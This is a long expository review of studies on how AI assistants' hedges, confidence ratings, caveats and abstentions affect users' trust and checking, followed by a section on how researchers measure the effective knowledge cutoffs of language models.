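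Two other experiments, which Warren and colleagues summarise, suggest that the effect depends on what is marked. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2025), programmers finished their tasks faster when they saw highlights on the parts of AI-written code they were likely to need to change. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), people who saw highlights on the uncertain parts of a model's answers accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

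### What people take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues tested confidence ratings on far more people. Some of their screenshots showed a high or low rating as a label, a percentage or a separate chat bubble. Others had icons for sources, with or without a sentence expressing high or low confidence. A control group saw only the answer. The ratings did not depend on whether the answer was right.

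Participants rated the accuracy of answers randomly labelled as high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled as low confidence at 3.62. This difference of 0.15 points is about the same as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, as one would expect from readers who could not check the answers and had no reason to think the labels were random.

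The form of the rating made little difference. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations, and this difference disappeared once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Participants then trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar result from Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

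Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell more sharply after a high-confidence error. In their interviews, a 17-year-old said he would be "very mad" about such an error and would probably not use AI again. The measured effect was much milder. Across right and wrong answers together, average trust fell by 0.57 points after a high rating and by 0.41 after a low one, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence about errors specifically is the interaction between the rating and the answer's correctness, which was statistically significant but explained only about 0.1% of the variation in trust changes that other factors had not already explained. Trust may also have fallen more sharply partly because people who see a high rating start with more trust to lose.

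The effects may be small partly because people interpret a confidence rating in conflicting ways, as they did in the interviews, and each interpretation would lead to different behaviour. For example, an answer about a city might contain 20 facts and carry the rating "85% confident".

| What the reader takes "85%" to mean | What the reader would expect | What the reader might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
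| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong | Check if a mistake would be costly |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | About three of the 20 facts are wrong | Look for three errors, even if there are none |
| The share that matches the cited source | About 17 facts come from the source | Check the other three |
| Agreement among sources | Most sources give the same answer | Ask whether the sources are any good |
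| Proof that the system has checked | The facts are safe to use | Nothing |

Only the first reading corresponds to calibration, so even a perfectly calibrated percentage could mislead everyone who reads it another way. Participants in the experiment were not asked how they interpreted the ratings, so it is unclear how common each reading is or how much it weakened the effects.

Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues were warier of medical answers, giving them lower marks overall, whatever the confidence rating. The researchers also suggest that the ratings worked less well for medical questions, but the effect of a high or low rating did not differ significantly between medicine, maths and gardening.

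### Sources and long answers

Links to sources can help people judge an answer if they open and read them, but can make people who only glance at them more likely to accept answers, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues studied this in a later experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Warren and colleagues, adding sources made people more confident in their own answers and appeared to make the model more credible. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the model, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

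People may also overstate how much they read. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants in the three groups with AI said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

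A hedge might encourage more people to open the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with only six participants, who opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones.

Long answers raise a different problem, because readers rarely have time to check every sentence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds and ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They tested it with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, who had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could make only five checks. Each person did the task once with the tool and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

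Participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they used the simpler labels, compared with 0.13 when they used the tool. They also finished in 22 minutes with the tool instead of 29. The tool was therefore much better at directing their attention. However, the texts were chosen to contain a moderate number of errors, and a ranked list of suspected errors would probably be less useful in a text that was almost entirely correct.

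The participants' judgements improved less. They correctly judged 72.5% of the passages they checked with the tool and 62.5% of those they checked with the labels, and the difference was not significant. About 97% of the passages they checked with the tool contained an error, so they would have done better by assuming that all of them were wrong. Some of the shortfall may come from checks on which they put off a decision, which the task allowed.

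Thirteen participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would otherwise have taken for granted, such as a birthplace. Six worried that it broke up their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. As with the puzzle, a display that marks some errors can make people less careful about the ones it misses. Mei and colleagues did not include a group that read the text without marks, so the experiment cannot show whether either display was better than none.

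### Hedges in real conversations

Participants in experiments have to judge an answer, but in ordinary use people can carry on without doing so. Biswas and Lin also studied how users replied to answers in the public conversations they analysed. They used a language model to sort 368,644 replies into those that accepted the answer, those that asked for support ("What is your source?") and those that disputed it. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers.

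Users asked for support for hedged answers slightly more often, and disputed them more often too, by a smaller margin. After an answer with uncertain wording, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. If users made ten requests for support for every 100 acceptances after plain answers, they would make 11 after hedged ones.

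The pattern was clearer when users wanted technical help. After hedged answers, these users made more requests for support and raised fewer disputes than after unhedged ones, and the ratio of requests to disputes was 26% higher. For example, a programmer who reads "this might be a version problem" has an obvious follow-up question.

The features of answers that Biswas and Lin measured, including hedges, links and refusals, predicted the user's next reply only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The topic, type of request and stage of the conversation predicted it a little better (0.59). Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers.

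These data cannot show whether hedges made users more careful. Models may hedge more on hard questions, where users would doubt the answers anyway. The researchers also did not know which answers were right, so they could not compare how often users accepted right and wrong ones. And a user who opened another tab to check an answer would be recorded as having accepted it.

### Why the results differ

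The table compares the three experiments that measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. It gives the change in acceptance, in percentage points, associated with each signal. The baseline is unhedged answers in the same group for Kim and colleagues, the description alone for Poelitz and colleagues, and the group that saw no scores for Villavicencio and colleagues.

| Signal | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap between them |
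| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person hedge, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | −3.0 | −8.4 | +5.4 |
| Impersonal hedge, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | −11.7 | −15.2 | +3.5 |
| Hedge on wrong moves only (Poelitz and colleagues) | −4.9 | −20.7 | +15.8 |
| Hedge from the model's uncertainty (Poelitz and colleagues) | −18.5 | −6.9 | −11.6 |
| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −6.1 | +3.4 | −9.5 |
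| Scores for reasoning steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Marked words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.3 |

The only large improvement came from hedges placed by researchers who knew the correct answers. It was also the only statistically significant change in the gap, and only under the less strict of two corrections for multiple comparisons. The most obvious explanation for the differences is therefore how well the hedges were placed. People responded to hedges in both puzzle groups, but one group saw hedges in the wrong places.

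The table also shows that a poor signal can sometimes help, because a warning is more useful to people who have a better source within reach. Kim and colleagues' hedges were random, but their participants could search the web, and the group without AI got 74.2% of the questions right that way. In the puzzle experiment, only the group that could see the board had a better source.

Checking answers helps less when the questions are hard. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment described carefully verifying the answers and being very confident in the results, but got only half of them right. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it is hard to say how many of the answers an ordinary person could have found. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which difficulty was also a problem. Confidence scores led people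 to accept the system's higher-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system.

The yes-or-no format of the medical experiments probably makes hedges look more useful than they would be in ordinary use. Rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only the right answer, "no", whereas someone who rejects a wrong date or drug dose still has to find the correct one.

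The participants also differed. Without any signal, Kim and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time in 2023, compared with 67.4% for Villavicencio and colleagues' graduates, many of whom said they already knew that AI makes things up. People who already check answers have less to gain from a warning. The search panel beside every answer may also have reminded the graduates to check.

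Different comparisons within one experiment can lead to different conclusions. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the 2024 medical study as finding that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That fits the results within the first-person group, where accuracy was 75.7% for hedged answers and 73.6% for unhedged ones. But between groups, people who saw first-person hedges were significantly more accurate than people who saw none. Both results could be true if seeing some hedges made people more careful with all the answers.

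Finally, rating an answer is different from acting on it. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues judged one screenshot, made no decision and could not open a source. They had so little reason to use the rating that small effects are not surprising, and the effects could be larger when a user has to choose a dose or pay a bill. The medical experiments did require decisions, but the researchers set the questions, and the decisions did not affect participants' own health.

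None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Someone who uses the same assistant every day can gradually learn whether its hedged answers are wrong more often. People reacted strongly when Warren and colleagues revealed the correct answer, so this experience could easily come to matter more than the wording of the hedge. Users could also stop reading the hedges if these keep turning out to be needless.

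## Does admitting uncertainty make an assistant seem less useful?

An assistant that admits doubt may withhold answers that were right, give people more to read and check, and get lower ratings from them. If it warns them too often, they may also start ignoring the warnings. These four problems need different solutions. For example, a better confidence signal helps the model withhold fewer right answers, but it won't help with a user who dislikes reading "I'm not sure".

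### Right answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Its developer then makes it abstain on the 200 questions where its confidence is lowest, 120 of which it would have got wrong. The model now gives 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 90%. But 80 users who would have got a right answer now get no answer.

If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, giving up 80 right answers to avoid 120 wrong ones is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 80/120, or about 0.67 points. The penalty is probably that high for a question about deposit protection, but not for a request for gift ideas. Abstaining may also inconvenience users, because they have to look elsewhere. If we deduct 0.2 points for each of the 200 abstentions, the total deduction is 40 points, and abstaining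 is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one point.

The gain depends on how well the confidence signal separates wrong answers from right ones. If the model had abstained on 200 answers at random, it would have removed about 40 errors and 160 right answers, and its accuracy would still be 80%. Even with a good signal, each further round of abstentions tends to remove more right answers per error, because the answers most likely to be wrong go first. The last row below shows a hypothetical case in which the next 200 answers contain only 40 errors.

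| Answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Accuracy on questions answered | Right answers lost per error avoided in this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | |
| 200 | 720 | 80 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 400 | 560 | 40 | 93% | 4 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy on the questions answered would count both steps as improvements. The second step is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than four points.

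The doubts that models express without being asked are a much weaker signal than the one in this example. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These figures imply that withholding every hedged answer would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers only from about 56% to 60%. Some test questions deliberately left out necessary details, so the models probably made more errors than they would in ordinary use.

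### Extra reading and checking

If the model in the first example hedged its 200 doubtful answers instead of withholding them, users would still get the 80 right ones. However, all 200 users would have a reason to check their answers, and 80 of them would find nothing wrong.

Checking an answer saves time on average when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes a minute and always finds the error. For the doubtful answers, 60% of which are wrong, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 1.7 minutes. For the other 800, 10% of which are wrong, a mistake would have to waste more than ten minutes. Hedging the right answers can therefore save people time overall by showing them which checks they can skip.

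Caveats take time to read even when nobody acts on them. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word caveat takes 7.5 seconds. Over 1,000 answers, that adds up to more than two hours, most of it spent reading caveats on answers that were right.

Caveats help some users less than others. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Some always checked and others never did, depending on their own characteristics. People who never check gain little from a caveat unless it persuades them to drop the answer. People who check everything could save time by not checking answers without caveats, but only if the model almost always adds a caveat when it is wrong.

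It isn't clear that most people resent checking AI responses. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, American chatbot users gave an average of 2.92 out of 5 to the statement that fact-checking them takes too much time, which is close to neutral. Their most common reason for checking was to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), and 38.9% checked because the subject was important.

People interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which covers how people use chatbots and news, tended to check an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. This suggests that people are least likely to check an error that fits what they already believe. A hedge could be worth the time it takes to read in those cases, since nothing else about the answer would make them suspicious.

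### Lower ratings

People who rate an answer often can't tell whether it is right, so their ratings may depend heavily on how it sounds. *Why we believe chatbots* argues more generally that people trust chatbots because they are fluent, confident and responsive, not because they are accurate.

For a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Hansen, Argot and Jacobsen had 24 people answer trivia questions with a chatbot that sounded certain in some conditions and uncertain in others. Participants rated the chatbot as significantly more competent when it sounded certain. The experiment was small, and people have little reason to value caution when answering trivia questions.

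Warnings can also lower ratings for a good reason. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine and hallucinated answers, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the hallucinated answers but not of the genuine ones. It also led people to click "dislike" more often. A developer who judged the warning by dislikes would consider it harmful, even though it had helped people notice false answers.

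Hedging may lower how confident a model seems much more than it lowers people's belief in the answer. When Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to wrong moves in their puzzle experiment, participants' ratings of the model's confidence fell by 50 points, but their estimates of whether the move was correct fell by only 17. The lower estimates were more accurate, since the moves were wrong.

Readers barely notice other hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated the chatbots as confident whether the wording was confident or tentative. One of the tentative answers was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The word "probably" expresses some doubt, but "just" reassures the reader, so this result may reflect a weak hedge more than a general failure of hedging. For some serious problems, such as a child's high fever, participants were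 less willing to follow the advice than their ratings of its confidence would suggest.

Style can also hide a difference in accuracy. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026) found that users rated an eloquent but incorrect system as highly as a curt but correct one, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. This comparison didn't test hedging, and a fluent answer can still express doubt. A developer who worries that hedges will lower ratings could try writing them more fluently before removing them.

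Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect with a conversational style. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave each participant false information. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think this happens because conversation makes people less likely to see the assistant as a machine that cannot make subjective judgements.

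These results make ratings a poor guide to whether an assistant should hedge, including when developers use them in training.

### When asking for more information raises satisfaction

Admitting that information is missing does not always lower an assistant's ratings. A clarifying question shows that the model lacks information, but it can also make the user feel that the assistant is paying attention. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or arranging a group dinner.

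Each decision came with three firm requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply immediately. Everyone saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement. In one case, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The faulty reply fit their choice to install it themselves, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive.

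| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Feeling that they needed to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing each reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

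All of these differences were statistically significant. The questions changed what people did with the replies, but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the assistant in general.

Participants were more satisfied partly because the replies reflected their answers to the questions. The share of replies they asked to change because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty replies (13 percentage points) as for correct ones (15 points), so the questions made people less demanding and hardly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

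Whether that is harmful depends on the assistant's accuracy. In the experiment, two-thirds of the replies were faulty. For every 100 replies, the questions led people to accept about five more correct ones and nine more faulty ones. If 90% of the replies were correct and people reacted in the same way, they would accept 13.5 more correct replies and only 1.3 more faulty ones. The questions would then be worth asking unless accepting a faulty reply did more than ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good.

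Most of the errors people missed were on subjects the assistant had asked about. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of replies with an error on one of those subjects, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make the matter feel settled, and that a reply that follows the user's stated choice may look carefully considered. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because products that ask questions normally also follow the user's answers.

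In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the supporting source. Because broken requirements were easier to find, the main experiment used only those, and it may underestimate how many factual errors people would accept.

A model can avoid the extra turn by answering at once and stating its assumption, for example "assuming you mean the city in New York". This adds only a few words and gives the user something specific to correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to. Only 27 of these answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first, and 52.0% of the 471 were wrong.

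### Uncertainty in statistics and news

Researchers have studied how uncertainty affects trust for longer in official statistics and journalism than in AI assistants. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly lowered their trust in the numbers and in the source. Most of that drop came from uncertainty expressed in words, while a numerical range had little effect on trust.

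This suggests that an assistant could give ranges for quantities without losing much usefulness. Unlike a refusal, a range still answers the question. For example, "the repair will probably cost £300 to £450" is more useful than "costs vary", and readers may trust it more.

The result doesn't apply to every kind of answer. A range isn't useful for a birthday or a legal deadline. If a model can't tell whether a limit is £85,000 or £120,000, "between £85,000 and £120,000" would be misleading, because the limit is one or the other. The model should give both figures and explain that the rule may have changed.

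A statistical office calculates its range by a known method, using information such as the size of a survey sample. A language model can write a range that looks just as precise without using such a method. A range also expresses doubt only about the size of something, while a model may have invented the fact itself. Readers have some reason to trust an official range, but they would need separate evidence that a model's ranges contain the right figure as often as they should.

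The advantage of numbers doesn't automatically extend to confidence percentages. Unlike a range such as "300 to 450", which is part of the answer, "85% confident" is a statement about the answer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, percentages led to slightly less trust than labels did.

### Warnings that people ignore

Warnings become less informative as a model improves, unless the model also gives fewer of them. If a notice appears on every answer, a user who checks each one finds an error in one answer out of five when the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, but only one in 50 when it is wrong 2% of the time. The notice is still true, but few of the checks it prompts are useful. Selective warnings are more informative: in the abstention example, a warning on the 200 least confident answers would be justified 60% of the time.

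Liao and Sundar compared several ways of warning people about the health assistant. One group saw only a small icon indicating that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button that checked whether there was evidence for the answer, which one group could choose to use and the other had to use. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button.

The icon alone did not lower trust. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and that nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so it is hard to tell how much the optional button itself lowered their trust. The compulsory version avoids that problem because everyone had to click.

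All the information in the experiment was false, so an effective warning should have lowered trust. The icon barely did, which would make it attractive to a company worried about ratings, but it probably protected no one. The button did lower trust in the false information, but the experiment included no true answers, so it does not show whether verification would have preserved trust in true ones.

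Participants submitted only one prompt each, so they could not have grown tired of the icon during the experiment. They may have learned to ignore similar notices in other products, or they may not have found the icon informative. To test whether people gradually stop noticing a warning, researchers would need to have participants use the same assistant many times, with some groups seeing the warning more often than others.

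### A rule for brief caveats

Developers have to decide how much perceived usefulness to give up so that an assistant can admit uncertainty. Anthropic made this choice in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which applies to the Claude website and mobile apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared it with the previous version and found a new instruction: "Disclaimers and caveats are brief, with most of the response on the main answer." The stated purpose is to keep responses concise and avoid overwhelming the person. Claude is also meant to give a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they request more depth.

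The rule lets the model give a caveat but limits its length. "I think the limit is £120,000, but check with the compensation scheme" contains a figure, a hedge and a place to check in one sentence. A paragraph about how language models can make mistakes would take longer to read and tell the user less. Shorter answers may also be safer in one respect, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made readers more confident in an answer.

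The case against the rule is that a model can cut the most useful part of a caveat when shortening it. If someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, a full answer might say that the combination is usually safe, but not for people with kidney disease or those over a certain dose. A brief version might replace those two conditions with "check with your pharmacist". The user would still see a caveat but wouldn't know whether it applied to them.

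A user who gets a high-level summary can't easily tell what it leaves out. They can ask for more detail, but they need a reason to think it matters. The people with the most to lose from a missing condition may be those who know least about the subject and are least likely to ask.

A better rule might make each caveat as long as the reader needs to act on it. One word would be enough for a film's release year, while a drug interaction might need three sentences. Anthropic may already make some such distinctions elsewhere. When Willison asked the model about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, its answer described further instructions that Anthropic adds depending on which features are enabled, including guidelines on web search and citations. The published rule is therefore only part of what determines how Claude qualifies its answers.

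A developer could test the rule by giving one group of users brief caveats and another group full ones, then measuring how often each group accepts wrong answers. Measuring satisfaction would not be enough, because satisfaction and the acceptance of faulty replies rose together in the clarifying-question experiment.

### Does disclosure lose users or keep them?

One position is that companies have a commercial reason to avoid disclosure, because users see refusals but not the errors that refusals prevent. The abstention example shows how large this difference can be if users notice 30% of the wrong answers they receive.

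| What happens in 1,000 questions | Model answers everything | Model abstains on 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 0 | 200 |
| Errors that users notice | 60 | 24 |
| Errors that users miss | 140 | 56 |

Abstaining cuts both kinds of error by 60%, but it raises the number of responses that users notice and find disappointing from 60 to 224 (24 errors and 200 refusals). It keeps more users only if a noticed error drives away more than about 5.6 times as many people as a refusal (200 refusals divided by the 36 noticed errors they prevent). A company that tracks complaints could easily conclude that the model should guess. Giving hedged answers to those 200 questions would probably lose fewer users than refusing, since people would still get an answer.

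The evidence for this position comes mostly from single-session ratings, including those in the Aalborg thesis. These ratings may predict which assistant people choose, but none of these experiments measured whether people later left for a more confident competitor or how much they would pay.

The opposing view is that disclosure protects trust because users eventually discover some errors. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants thought a low-confidence rating would prepare them for a wrong answer. One said, "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect." Participants found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one would put them off using the system. These were reactions to imagined situations, and the effect in the later experiment was much milder.

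In that experiment, Warren and colleagues also told people whether the chatbot's answer was right, then asked how likely they were to use or recommend it. They report that the confidence and source indicators no longer had an effect at that point. This is some evidence that hedging does not put people off once they know how good the answer was, but the experiment measured only intentions after one exchange.

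*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) tests repeated use more directly. Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on a system's answers over a series of rounds. A few answers with misleading confidence damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. This supports the view that confident errors do lasting harm. Correct answers given with low confidence also damaged trust, which supports part of the commercial objection. However, participants learned whether each answer was right, which chatbot users often do not.

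People keep using assistants that make mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. But the survey included only people who used a chatbot at least monthly, so it excluded anyone who had stopped using chatbots after a bad error.

Admitting uncertainty is most likely to increase users' trust in an assistant when they soon find out whether its answers were right. A programmer who runs the code learns within minutes whether the assistant's stated uncertainty was justified, and can come to value an assistant that hedges in the right places. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects may never find out that the answer was wrong, so an assistant that didn't disclose its uncertainty would lose little trust, even though the user might have needed the warning more.

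## How old is a model's knowledge, and can the model tell?

Meta gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that it released a year later. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on events in the news and found that its knowledge thinned out in February 2023 and mostly ended that September. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on share prices and economic statistics and found that its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. These dates can all be right because a stated cutoff usually describes the training data, while an effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that a model knows facts of a given kind. One model can therefore have several effective cutoffs.

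### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

People keep writing about events for years after they happen. Suppose an event gets 100 web pages in the month it happens and ten more in every later month. Text collected one month later includes 110 pages about it, and text collected three years later includes 460. Events from the last months before a cutoff therefore appear less often in the training data than similar older events, and models are more likely to get rarely repeated facts wrong.

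Training data can lean heavily towards the past. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the training text of OLMo2, an open model whose data end in December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on daily news questions and found that the performance of every model declined faster after about September 2021. It suggests that earlier periods take up too much of the training text.

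Training data also contain old copies of pages that have since changed. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the training data of RedPajama, an open model, were versions from before 2023, although its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Many of the older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where a collection dated 2023 can include Wikipedia text from as early as 2016. Someone who asks such a model for tax advice could get the rules for an earlier year than its stated cutoff suggests.

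Developers try to remove duplicate pages, but their software can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of FalconRW, another open model, excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but copies of its articles on other sites were still included.

Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a widely used training set, by design gives triple weight to a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it matched that month closely. Pythia, one of these models, matched an earlier date when trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, because older copies from the web then made up more of its Wikipedia text.

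Some developers then train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, which can contain newer facts. The model may therefore know one period thoroughly and the next only incompletely. A single date can't describe this difference, which is one reason Anthropic's two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, five months apart, are more informative than either alone.

### Comparing dated versions of a document

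Cheng and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to estimate it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the opening of each version. The measure is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that the model gives to the tokens in the text:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

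Lower perplexity means a better prediction. If a model gives the tokens of an article's 2019 version an average probability of 0.25 (the logarithmic average from earlier), the perplexity is 4. If it gives the 2023 version an average of 0.20, the perplexity is 5. The 2019 version is therefore closer to what the model learned. The researchers averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

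For models trained on the Pile, this month was March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, it was mid-2019, nearly four years before its Wikipedia copy. For FalconRW, it was around January 2020, although its web data ran to February 2023. Larger and smaller versions of the same model gave the same date, and 100 articles were enough to reproduce the main results.

The researchers also tested models on New York Times articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, consistent with their stated cutoffs. News articles usually stay the same after publication, while editors keep revising encyclopedia pages, so the stated cutoff was a better guide to the models' knowledge of news than to their knowledge of pages that change, such as a page about deposit protection.

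The month with the lowest perplexity shows which version of a document a model has learned best, and that version may be much older than the newest text in its training data. RedPajama's result of mid-2019 doesn't mean the model has no information about 2022. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every provider returns.

### Asking about events in the news

Pęzik and colleagues needed only the models' answers. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. Nobody should have been able to answer these before the news came out. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel early on 4 December 2024. The researchers instructed each model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

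Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. A statistical method then detects dates at which the average score changes abruptly. The table compares these dates with the cutoffs stated by the developers and those the models give when asked.

| Model | Stated by the developer | Given by the model | Measured drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
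| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on questions about the period before February 2023, 0.93 on questions about the period from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on questions about later dates. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of these questions, respectively. A user who relied on the stated cutoff of January 2025 would have had no warning that the model's knowledge weakened nearly two years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main pretraining ended in early 2023 and that a later stage added selected newer text.

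That explanation is plausible for one model but less convincing for all of them. Twelve of the 35 models tested had their first drop in February 2023, and those twelve came from nine developers. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month. A shared source of web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions could explain the coincidence.

The models also differed in how they handled questions past the end of their knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions after its last drop, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and gave mostly wrong or incomplete answers to the rest. Refusals can also make the measured date too early. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, the model may decline even when it has learned the answer.

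Settings can also affect the measurement. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), which audits models for knowledge of what happened after a given date, requires testers to fix and report whether the model reasons before it answers and how much numerical precision it uses. A product that runs the same model with different settings may have a different effective cutoff.

### The year implied by a model's grammar

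Verb tenses in the training text are another clue to its date. Writers normally use the past tense for past years and the future tense for future years. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They defined the current year implied by the model's grammar as the first year for which the present and future forms were more likely than the past forms.

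Across 13 models that had not yet gone through post-training, the year estimated from verb tense differed from the end of the training data by an average of about ten months, and the date with the lowest perplexity differed by 2.71 years. Verb tense is therefore better for estimating when the data end. Perplexity is still useful for finding which version of a page a model is likely to repeat, which someone asking about a tax rule needs to know.

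The tense test also suggests that later training can update a model. The smaller of two OLMo2 models had an implied year of 2021 after its first stage of pretraining and 2023 after its second. The larger model's implied year moved from 2022 to 2024. The second-stage text also implied a later year.

The researchers compared this with asking the model directly what year it was. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers to ten versions of this question averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most frequent year in the post-training examples. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model answered 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022.

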